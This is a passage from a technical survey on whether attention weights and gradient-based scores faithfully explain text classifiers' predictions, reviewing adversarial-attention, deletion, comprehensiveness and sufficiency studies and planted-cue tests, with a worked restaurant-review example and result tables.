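Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the film review's label. They say that two sets of weights that give the same output are equally plausible explanations, so it is misleading to present the learned weights as the reason. They assume that a prediction has only one correct explanation, or a few closely related ones.

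Wiegreffe and Pinter reject that assumption. They say that attention offers an explanation, not the only possible one, and that a two-way classifier makes alternatives easy to find because it reduces a whole text to one number. If token i has value v_i, its weight a_i has to satisfy only two equations, apart from not being negative:

a_1 + … + a_n = 1

a_1v_1 + … + a_nv_n = z

The weights must sum to 1 and keep the logit unchanged, so a text of n tokens has n − 2 weights free to vary. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 free. If the original weights are all positive, any text of three or more tokens has other weights that give exactly the same logit. Finding such alternatives is therefore not evidence about a particular classifier, and the search is informative only about how different they can be.

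*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that a large divergence is hard to interpret unless researchers already know the plausible explanations for a dataset. The new weights could be artificial, or they could point to other evidence that also supports the label. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that there may be several plausible explanations, but would want a model to highlight all of them.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on what the highlight is supposed to mean. "Superb" supplied 0.8 of the restaurant review's logit, which is true even though other weights would have given the same total. But saying that the review got a positive label because the classifier attended to "superb" implies that different attention would have led to a different label, and the shuffling test shows that it often wouldn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a meaningful requirement for this stronger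 claim.

### Whether detached weights are a fair comparison

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other main objection is that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the layer that computes them, which was trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and did not show that any attention layer would produce them. They concede that the trained layer may be unlikely to produce such weights.

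The alternative attention weights for the restaurant review have this problem. They give "but" two thirds of the attention and "service" none, which the invented classifier could never do. It always gives the two words equal attention because they have the same embedding, (0, 0).

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. For the first, they trained models whose attention weights were always equal. On AG News and 20 Newsgroups, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, and they dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They considered SST borderline but kept it. The result shows that a task doesn't require attention, but a classifier trained with attention may still use its weights, because the equal-weight models learned to work with equal weights from the start.

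The second test used eight models that differed only in their random starting values to measure how much attention varies without any attempt to change it. Attention was similar across the models on SST but varied widely on negative diabetes cases. A divergent set of weights for those cases is therefore less surprising than it first appears. The variation still matters to users, because two equally good classifiers could highlight different parts of the same record.

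For the third test, they trained a complete new model on each dataset to give the same predictions as the original while attending to different tokens. The table shows F1 scores for these adversaries, and also for the fourth test, which used a simpler model without context:

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
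| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| No context, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| No context, learns its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| No context, weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| No context, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM adversaries matched the original models' F1 closely, with average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace greatly exaggerated how easily attention can change, but that their basic claim has some support. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results support that claim more strongly than this table does. Another IMDb adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905.

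These adversaries avoid the problem of detached weights, but each is a different model from the original and may reach the same label in a different way. Its attention could accurately explain its own predictions without making the original's attention wrong. The test shows that good predictions do not determine where a model attends, but it does not show whether a given model's weights explain its own predictions.

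Later experiments showed limits to these adversaries. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* obtained very different attention while keeping a trained model's parameters, but accuracy dropped sharply. Training a new model avoided the drop, which suggests that the other layers have to adapt to the new weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to produce whole-model adversaries for question answering and sentence pairs, but the adversaries' attention did not differ from the original model's. The results for classification may therefore not hold for tasks where attention has to link two texts. In general, training can change both attention and gradient explanations while predictions stay nearly the same.

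### Giving the weights to a simpler model

The fourth test is whether learned attention weights contain useful information about the tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model that processes each token separately and then takes a weighted average of the results. The model did better on all four datasets with attention weights from the original LSTM than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. On the diabetes dataset, F1 was 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. Learned attention is therefore not arbitrary, since it improves a model that has no access to context.

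The adversaries' weights were much less useful on three of the four datasets. The adversaries in the last row of the table have more divergent attention than those in the third row. On IMDb, the last-row adversary had an F1 of 0.905, but the simpler model's F1 was only 0.700 with that adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversaries lost some of the information about the data that ordinary attention captures.

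The low scores may have another cause. If an LSTM stores information about other words at a full stop, a large weight there is accurate, but the simpler model receives only the full stop and learns nothing from it. The test therefore favors attention to words that are informative on their own.

A good score can also be misleading, because the pattern of the weights can reveal the LSTM's decision to the simpler model, just as a highlight in FRESH can encode the label. The test can therefore show that the weights are useful without showing that they explain the LSTM's predictions.

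### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test than Jain and Wallace did, checking only whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of how earlier layers had changed the original words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and recomputed the output. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk towards zero, making it unlike any the classifier was trained on.

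They trained 24 models, covering six designs and four datasets: Yahoo Answers topics and review ratings from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. Each dataset had five or ten classes. Some models applied their final attention layer to words and others to whole sentences.

Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near-ties. This gives some support for using attention weights as explanations. But in the recurrent models that attend to sentences, removing the largest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found these low figures surprising because the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weigh.

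They then removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four orders:

- attention weight, largest first
- the slope of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, largest first
- attention weight times that slope
- random order

Removing attention weights from largest to smallest often changed the prediction in fewer removals than random order, but generally took more than the two orders that used gradients. Sixteen of the models had an encoder, meaning layers that add context before the attention layer. In ten of these, ordering by gradient alone took fewer removals than ordering by attention on more than half of the texts. In all 16, it took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often reduced the number slightly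 further.

Changing the restaurant review's positive label takes at least two removals. In slope order, "superb" goes first and then "food", which brings the logit to −0.14. In attention order, the full stop goes first, and "Slow" and "superb" tie for second. If "superb" goes next, the label also changes after two removals. If "Slow" goes next, the label changes at the fourth removal or later, because removing this complaint makes the review more positive.

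The example also shows why the test favours gradients. Unlike attention, the slope has a sign, so it ranks evidence for the predicted class first. It also estimates the effect of changing a weight, which is almost exactly what the test measures. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they defined importance narrowly and that attention might be better at finding representations that matter to any class.

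In 14 of the 24 models, removing the single item with the largest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the one with the steepest slope. Gradients did better overall because they chose better sets when several items had to be removed. Attention may therefore be the better of the two for a highlight that marks only one item, but weight times slope did better than attention in all 24 models.

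Recurrent models that attended to words often kept their decision until a large share of the representations, and in some cases nearly all of them, had been removed. Decisions changed much sooner when each representation could include context from only its two neighbours on either side. In models with no encoder, attention was as good as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across many representations, so removing a few of them has little effect.

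### From one attention layer to transformers

In these recurrent classifiers, the attention layer comes just before the output, so researchers can change its weights while keeping every representation fixed. In a transformer, changing one layer's attention weights changes the representations that the next layer receives, and therefore that layer's queries, keys and weights. According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues argue that a causal explanation requires changing attention while everything else stays the same, and that deep networks do not allow this. Eggen and colleagues argue that altering a transformer's weights without retraining produces a model that no training run would have reached.

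Bastings and Filippova also report Vashishth and colleagues' objection that single-text classification is the wrong task for these tests because attention matters little there. Random weights barely affect text classification, but equal weights make machine translation much worse. This limits what we can conclude from the 2019 results about attention in general, but not about highlights for text classifiers.

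*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) quotes a definition from Brunner and colleagues, who call a transformer head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. If each value vector has d numbers, the weights have to satisfy d + 1 equations. In the base version of BERT, d is 64, so for a text of more than 65 tokens, other weights would give the same output for that head, although its queries and keys may be unable to produce them.

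Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, put a single attention layer on top of BERT and other encoders. They then deleted tokens in order of attention until the predicted label changed. This took an average of 59% of the tokens with BERT, the most of the five encoders tested, and 41% with an encoder that processes each token separately. The result extends the finding about context to a transformer encoder, but the experiment does not test BERT's own attention heads.

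Eggen and colleagues did use those heads, in BERT classifiers for SST, IMDb and AG News. In deletion tests on IMDb, the classification token's attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.133, against 0.039 for random scores. Multiplying the weights by their positive gradients raised comprehensiveness to 0.236. The three scores ranked in the same order on SST and AG News. As in the recurrent models, attention carries some information about importance, and gradients add a lot of further information.

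In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in four decoder models by adding a constant to the similarity scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This did not help GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. It seemed to harm the larger Llama, and in OPT the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

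Yet some of the same tokens did affect predictions. In OPT, replacing prepositions lowered the probability of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words did at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the content of their representations rather than the amount of attention they receive.

The experiment is limited because its models predicted words rather than labels, and the Llama results come from only two random seeds each. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention rose at a distance of five tokens, but did not confirm this at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens where they report no effect. Changing every head in the same way could also hide heads in which extra attention helps. Still, in both this experiment and the 2019 shuffling tests, attention could shift noticeably without a matching change in the model's prediction.

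### Training attention to be more faithful

If context causes much of the problem, one remedy is to keep each representation closer to its own word. Bastings and Filippova describe two attempts with recurrent models. Mohankumar and colleagues trained the representations within a text to differ more from one another. Removing highly weighted representations then changed decisions more easily. *Staying True to Your Word* adds a training objective that ties each representation more strongly to its word.

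*Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) aims at robustness instead. At each training step, it makes the small change to the attention scores that would most increase the classifier's error, and trains the classifier to predict correctly despite that change. This may make attention more stable, but it conflicts with Jain and Wallace's criterion. They count it against attention when different weights barely change the output, and this training encourages that result, at least for small changes.

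Chrysostomou and Aletras add information that does not depend on context. Their method, task-scaling, learns a score s_i for each word in the vocabulary and includes it in the attention layer's sum:

text vector = sum over i of a_i s_i h_i

Here a_i is the attention weight and h_i is the contextual representation. In the simplest version, the method learns one number per word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the entries to get s_i.

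They tested the method on five datasets and with two types of attention. With the simplest version, F1 never fell by more than 0.02. The table shows the average share of tokens they had to delete to change the label, where lower is better:

| Encoder | Attention order, ordinary | Attention order, task-scaled | Weight × gradient order, ordinary | Weight × gradient order, task-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
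| BERT | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Convolutional network | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Each token separately | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Most of the gain appears only when the attention weight is multiplied by its gradient. This is because a token's contribution now depends on a_i, s_i and h_i together, and the gradient with respect to a_i includes s_i, while the attention weight alone does not. Attention alone became slightly worse at identifying the single most important token. Deleting the token with the highest attention weight changed 7.3% of labels, down from 8.4%, with one type of attention, and 4.3%, down from 5.4%, with the other.

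The comparison is also between classifiers that were trained differently. In most cases, task-scaling reduced the number of deletions even for gradient × input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores, which are not attention scores. The task-scaled classifiers may rely on fewer words, which would make any good explanation shorter, or their decisions may be easier to change. Deleting tokens in random order from the inputs to both kinds of classifier would help to separate these possibilities.

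## Deleting spans to see whether the prediction moves

Deleting words and running the classifier again can test any highlight, whether it came from attention, gradients or a person, while changing the attention weights can test only attention. If the classifier relied on "superb food", the probability of "positive" should fall when those words are deleted and stay high when only they remain.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

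DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into measures in 2020, as part of a benchmark called ERASER. Shanklin and colleagues restate the definitions. Let s be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let R be the highlighted text:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, and lower sufficiency is better. The class stays the same throughout, so s still refers to "positive" even if the shortened review gets a negative label. The four spans of the restaurant review give these results:

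| Span | Logit without the span | Comprehensiveness | Logit of the span alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow service | 2.00 | −0.15 | −1.33 | 0.52 |
| but | 1.11 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.23 |
| superb food | −0.14 | 0.27 | 3.67 | −0.24 |
| . | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

"Superb food" is the best span on both measures. Deleting it changes the label, and keeping only it raises the probability above the original 0.73, because that also removes the complaint. Deleting "Slow service" makes the review more positive, so that span's comprehensiveness is negative.

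The full stop has more attention than any other token, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction. On its own it gives a logit of exactly 1.0, so it looks fully sufficient, but only because its value equals the logit of the whole review. Sufficiency compares two outputs, so it can't distinguish a span that supplied the evidence from one that happens to produce the same probability.

Both measures use probabilities, which hardly change when the classifier is confident. An average over a dataset therefore depends mostly on texts where the classifier was unsure, unless researchers measure logits instead.

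### Deleting tokens together

Deleting "superb" alone lowers the logit by 0.75, and deleting "food" alone lowers it by 0.22. These add up to 0.97, but deleting both lowers it by 1.14. After "superb" is deleted, "food" has a larger share of the remaining attention and its value of 3 is further above the remaining average, so deleting it then lowers the logit by 0.39 instead of 0.22.

A test of a span has to delete the whole span at once, because adding up the effects of deleting each token separately can underestimate the span's effect or miss it altogether. In a review that says "superb" twice, deleting either one might change the prediction little, because the other would still support the label.

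The combined deletion also checks the summed token scores for "superb food". Gradient × input predicted a fall of 1.52 and integrated gradients 1.34, both too high. The sum of the weight × value products, 1.1, was closest.

### Several lengths and a random control

Deleting only one number of tokens can give a misleading result, so many studies delete several fractions, such as the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and average the results. The table shows the comprehensiveness of the one, two and three highest-scoring tokens in the restaurant review. Attention has two columns because "Slow" and "superb" tie for second place. The last column averages over every possible choice of the same number of tokens.

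| Tokens deleted | Integrated gradients | Attention, "superb" before "Slow" | Attention, "Slow" before "superb" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

At two tokens, attention is either slightly better than integrated gradients or much worse than random, depending on how the tie is broken. The average is clearer evidence that integrated gradients find the supporting words.

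The random control has to match the highlight in shape as well as length. The adjacent pair selected by attention, "food .", has a comprehensiveness of 0.07, which is well above the 0.02 for two random tokens but only slightly above the 0.06 average for two random adjacent tokens. Adjacent pairs score higher in this review because one of them is "superb food" and none combines "superb" with "Slow".

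Published averages are often not comparable across studies. Eggen and colleagues delete 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text, but their formula divides the total change in the prediction by five. Deleting 0% changes nothing, so if their code follows the formula, their average is the sum of three changes divided by five. This does not affect comparisons within their study.

### Results for encoder classifiers

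Atanasova and colleagues also measured faithfulness in their 2020 comparison, which did not include attention. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, highest scores first, and measured how well the model still classified the test set. The table gives the area under that performance curve for BERT. Lower is better, because it means performance fell sooner.

| Order of masking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
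|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Unsigned gradient × input | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, averaged with its sign | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

On sentence pairs and tweets, the unsigned gradient scores were far better than random. On film reviews, no method clearly beat random for BERT. That test set had only 199 reviews, and the gradient norm's result had a standard deviation of 9 points across five training runs.

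The signed scores did about as badly as random, or worse. This is the opposite of the restaurant review, where the unsigned scores do worse because they select "Slow" and "superb", and deleting both leaves the logit at 1.0. A signed score is more informative only if its sign is usually right, and in BERT the sign of gradient × input may be unreliable, as Ancona and colleagues found for a large image classifier.

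Eggen and colleagues also measured sufficiency in their deletion tests, and included SHAP. Their attention scores use the classification token's weights, averaged over BERT's layers and heads:

| Score | SST-2, comp. | SST-2, suff. | IMDb, comp. | IMDb, suff. | AG News, comp. | AG News, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Attention × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
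| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |

Adding the gradient improved both measures on all three datasets and brought attention close to SHAP, which needs many more runs of the model. But the study ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores, which puts SHAP at a disadvantage. SHAP gives negative scores to evidence against the label, and deleting that evidence raises the label's probability. On the restaurant review, ranking integrated gradients by absolute value would put "Slow" second, and the comprehensiveness of the top two tokens would drop from 0.27 to 0. Attention times its positive gradient avoids this problem because it has no negative scores.

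The study includes no ordinary gradient saliency. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*, compared attention directly with integrated gradients and Shapley values. They used BERT and BART, a transformer with both an encoder and a decoder, on sentence pairs and on claims paired with evidence. From each method they produced three kinds of explanation:

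- single tokens
- pairs of tokens, one from each text
- pairs of spans, one from each text

Three pairs of spans contain many more tokens than three single tokens, so deleting them would naturally have a larger effect. Sun and colleagues therefore counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs and added tokens or token pairs to the other explanations to match that count. Their random baseline matched the average count. They then measured how often deletion changed the predicted label, which ignores smaller changes in probability.

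In 12 comparisons across two models, two datasets and three scoring methods, single tokens had the highest comprehensiveness in seven, token pairs in five and span pairs in none. Sun and colleagues explain that spans include words that make them coherent but contribute nothing to the prediction. When the number of tokens to delete is fixed, each such word takes the place of a more influential one. In the restaurant review, for example, deleting "superb" and the full stop lowers the probability slightly more than deleting "superb food".

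Span pairs still beat the random baseline on comprehensiveness every time. Sun and colleagues also report that span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven of the 12 comparisons, and single tokens in three. The sufficiency result is hard to interpret because higher values are better under their equation, but they state in their graph captions that lower is better.

Attention and Shapley values generally had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients. For single tokens, attention was best on BERT and Shapley values were best on BART. The researchers took the attention scores from the one last-layer head they had picked as the most important, so the result may not hold for an average over all heads.

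### Results for decoder models

Huang and Chan tested prompted classifiers built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They deleted tokens in steps of 5% and recorded how often the label changed. To keep Llama answering in the right format after a deletion, they added the markers that open the model's reply. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

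| Model and dataset | Attention | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDb | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Mistral, IMDb | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

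For sentiment, last-layer attention beat every gradient method on both models, and the gradient methods were mostly close to random. On BoolQ, gradients beat attention, although integrated gradients led only narrowly on Mistral. The ranking of methods therefore depended more on the task than on the model. One possible reason is that answering a question requires matching it to the passage in earlier layers, which last-layer attention does not show.

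They also ran the test in reverse, starting without the text and restoring the highest-scoring tokens first. Attention again did better on sentiment and gradients on BoolQ, but this time the gradient methods clearly beat random on sentiment too. With Llama on IMDb, where lower is now better, the plain gradient scored 0.136, attention 0.085 and random 0.172. The gradient methods seem to identify words that can restore a label, even though removing those words first changes the prediction little when a long review has plenty of other evidence.

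On Llama, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did worse in both tests with its rescaled similarity scores than with ordinary attention weights. Its average deletion score was 0.269 with the rescaled scores and 0.284 with ordinary attention weights. Attention alone scored 0.276.

### Keeping tokens at random

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test that uses the size of the scores. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces the embedding with zeros. It then measures how far the model's whole output distribution moves. For comprehensiveness, the test reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be replaced.

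Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in this test. Scores with a higher average keep more of the text, which brings the output closer to the one for the full text. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores then did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.089.

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens, π. Without it, the attention weights in the restaurant review would keep one token on average. For π = 0.5, α is about 0.37, which gives the full stop a 64% chance of staying, "Slow" and "superb" 55% each, and the other three tokens 43% each. The test repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

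On this corrected test, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. This advantage is less convincing than it looks, because Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, using the same kind of evaluation, but ran most of the other methods with default settings.

The averages can also depend heavily on one dataset. For one of the two models, attention averaged 0.768 across five datasets, below the 0.779 for random scores. But the scores on BoolQ ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while all the others were below 1, so BoolQ dominated the average. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57, gradient × input 0.55 and random 0.50, which puts attention second among the nine methods, 0.001 behind the first.

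On SST-2, random scores had higher soft comprehensiveness than attention and all three gradient methods for both models, although attention had clearly beaten random scores in the ordinary deletion test. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention averaged higher than the three gradient methods on both soft measures, at 0.416 against at most 0.385 for comprehensiveness and 0.619 against at most 0.603 for sufficiency. These results do not support a fixed ranking of attention and gradients for decoder models.

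### Deleted text is unlike the training data

Deleting "superb food" leaves the broken sentence "Slow service but .". The invented classifier just averages the remaining values, but a real one's probability may fall because the input is unfamiliar as well as because the praise is missing. A random control also produces broken sentences, so it removes some of the effect of unfamiliar input, but only if the random deletions damage the text in a similar way.

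Keeping only the highlight can produce even stranger results. Atanasova and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues, who removed most of a text's tokens and found that models stayed confident in their predictions when given only a few leftover words that looked like nonsense to people. A good sufficiency score may therefore reflect how a model handles fragments, and be weak evidence of how it processed the full text.

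The problem may have affected Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's (2026) study of dementia detection, *Behind the [MASK]*. They trained three BERT classifiers on speech transcripts. One predicted a diagnosis word at a masked position in a prompt, and the other two used the classification token. The researchers scored words with integrated gradients and masked those that most supported a diagnosis of dementia.

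For the transcript-only classifier, masking the top 5% of words lowered the predicted probability of dementia by 0.026, masking 20% lowered it by 0.014, and masking 50% lowered it by 0.007. If all the masked words supported the diagnosis, masking more of them should have lowered the probability further. Perhaps the scores were wrong for many of the words, or perhaps heavy masking made the transcript resemble impaired speech. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde acknowledge the second possibility when a large share of words is masked, and cite a 2021 study of the problem by Hase and colleagues.

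The prompt-based classifier was the most accurate of the three, at 83% against 81%, but its highlights did worst. Restoring the top half of its supporting words lowered the probability of dementia by 0.09, but raised it by 0.12 for the other two. One of those two was given the same prompt, so the prompt's wording cannot explain the difference on its own. However, the test included no random ranking, so restoring any half of a transcript could account for part of the 0.12 rise.

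Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the text's length and the positions of the other words, but it can change which highlight looks best. Suppose the invented classifier had a mask token that behaved like the full stop, with an unnormalised attention of 3 and a value of 1:

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness, deleted | Comprehensiveness, masked |
|---|---|---|
| "superb food" | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| "superb" and "." | 0.28 | 0.12 |

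Deleting "superb" and the full stop moves the prediction slightly more than deleting "superb food". Masking reverses the order, because replacing the full stop with a token just like it has no effect. Researchers should therefore state how they removed words, and a ranking that holds under both methods deserves more trust.

Huang and Chan's soft test also requires a choice between letting attention adjust to the altered text and keeping it as it was for the original. If the full stop keeps its weight of 0.3 and its value becomes zero, the restaurant review's logit falls to 0.7. If the full stop is removed and its attention passes to the other tokens, the logit stays at 1.0. With attention fixed, the plain gradient and gradient × input had slightly better soft sufficiency than attention on both models. Fixing attention measures the content each token contributed, while letting it adjust measures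 what the classifier would do with a different text.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to retrain the classifier after deletion. The ROAR method removes the highest-scoring features from the training and test data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. The shortened test texts then resemble the new model's training data, but the new model may base its decisions on different words from the original. If every "superb" were deleted from a set of reviews, the new classifier could learn to use "delicious", and accuracy might barely change even though the original classifier had relied on "superb". Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model instead of comparing the outputs of a fixed one.

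Another is to mask random words while training the classifier, as Madsen and colleagues have proposed, so that masked texts resemble its training data. The test then applies to the same model that makes the predictions. But an existing classifier would need further training first, and that may change which words it uses.

Replacing a word with a plausible alternative keeps the text natural. ReAGent, one of the scoring methods that Huang and Chan tested, uses a second language model to suggest replacements. The result depends on which replacement is used. Changing "superb" to "excellent" would hardly move the prediction, while changing it to "terrible" would move it more than deleting the word. The replacement acts as a baseline, much like the neutral text in integrated gradients.

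Soft tests don't require a cut-off, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with some embeddings set to zero may still differ from any natural input.

### When the measures disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank highlights differently even with a perfectly familiar input. In the restaurant review, "superb" and the full stop score slightly better than "superb food" on comprehensiveness (0.28 against 0.27) but worse on sufficiency (−0.17 against −0.24).

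Eggen and colleagues' results on IMDb show the same reversal. Attention times its positive gradient had better comprehensiveness than SHAP (0.236 against 0.178) but worse sufficiency (0.208 against 0.179). Using absolute values may explain part of SHAP's lower comprehensiveness.

Larger conflicts arise when a text contains several pieces of evidence that could each support the label alone. If a review praises the food, the service and the view, deleting any one of these phrases changes the prediction little. In "not worth it", by contrast, deleting "not" may reverse the label, even though "not" alone would give the classifier almost no evidence.

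The proof by Shanklin and colleagues that such reversals are possible also covers a third measure, infidelity, which comes from Yeh and colleagues. It uses the scores to predict how much the output will change when the input changes, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

For single-token deletions in the restaurant review, measured on the logit, infidelity is 0.03 for integrated gradients and 0.06 for gradient × input. Doubling all the integrated-gradients scores would raise infidelity to 0.33, but every top-k highlight would stay the same, and so would its comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Infidelity is therefore a suitable test for scores that readers will interpret as amounts. It is a poor test of attention weights, which are not meant to predict changes in a logit.

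Shanklin and colleagues sort eight measures into three groups: those that check whether scores predict changes in the output, those that disturb the highlighted features, and those that keep the highlighted features or disturb the rest. They argue that the measures disagree because each tests a different claim, not just because of measurement error. A highlight on "superb food" could mean that the label depended on those words or that those words alone would have been enough, and the highlight doesn't show which.

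They conclude that the answer has to depend on the intended use, and illustrate this with the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored and must include every principal reason. Suppose an applicant has high debt and a short credit history, and either alone would have been enough for a refusal. A notice that named only the debt would do well on sufficiency but omit a principal reason.

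Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. They use Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of related features, then list the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a faithfulness test that replaces different sets of factors with the reference values and checks whether the score falls more when the set includes more of the named reasons. The test's results depend on the reference profile, so a lender would have to justify the choice of profile as well.

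A developer looking for a spurious cue needs to know how much the prediction depends on a phrase, which comprehensiveness measures. Ideally, the developer deletes the phrase both alone and together with similar phrases. Sufficiency is a better measure for a moderator who has to quote a short passage when removing a post, because the moderator needs a passage that the classifier would flag without the rest of the post.

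## Planting a cue whose importance is known

Deletion tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows which words the classifier used. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the classifier on data with a planted cue that predicts the label. After confirming that the classifier relies on the cue, they count how often an explanation method ranks the cue's tokens first. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests especially useful for text, where many spurious cues are words or templates that are easy to insert.

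Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure that works like this:

1. Choose a cue, such as the made-up token "#0" for negative texts and "#1" for positive ones.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert a cue into each copy, and give the copy the label that the cue dictates, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, and make a test set in which every text contains a cue.
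3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first classifier labels almost every text in the new test set correctly, while the second does no better than chance. The first should also still work on ordinary texts.
5. Score the tokens of the test texts with each method.
6. Measure how many of the top-ranked tokens belong to the cue.

If "#0" appeared in the restaurant review, the first classifier should call the review negative, and a faithful explanation should rank "#0" above "superb".

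### Gradient scores on single tokens and pairs

Bastings and colleagues tested three types of cue:

- Single token: "#0" or "#1" determines the label by itself.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two imitate cues such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone means little. To stop the classifier from relying on just one of the tokens, the researchers also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels.

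The datasets were SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The added texts made each dataset 20% larger. The classifiers were a bidirectional LSTM and BERT. They were at least 99.7% accurate on the test sets with cues, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

The table gives precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. This is measured on the top token for single-token cues and the top two for the others. Each cell lists precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. LIME and the last version of integrated gradients in each group replace words with an unknown-word or mask token.

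| Model | Score | SST-2 | IMDb | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
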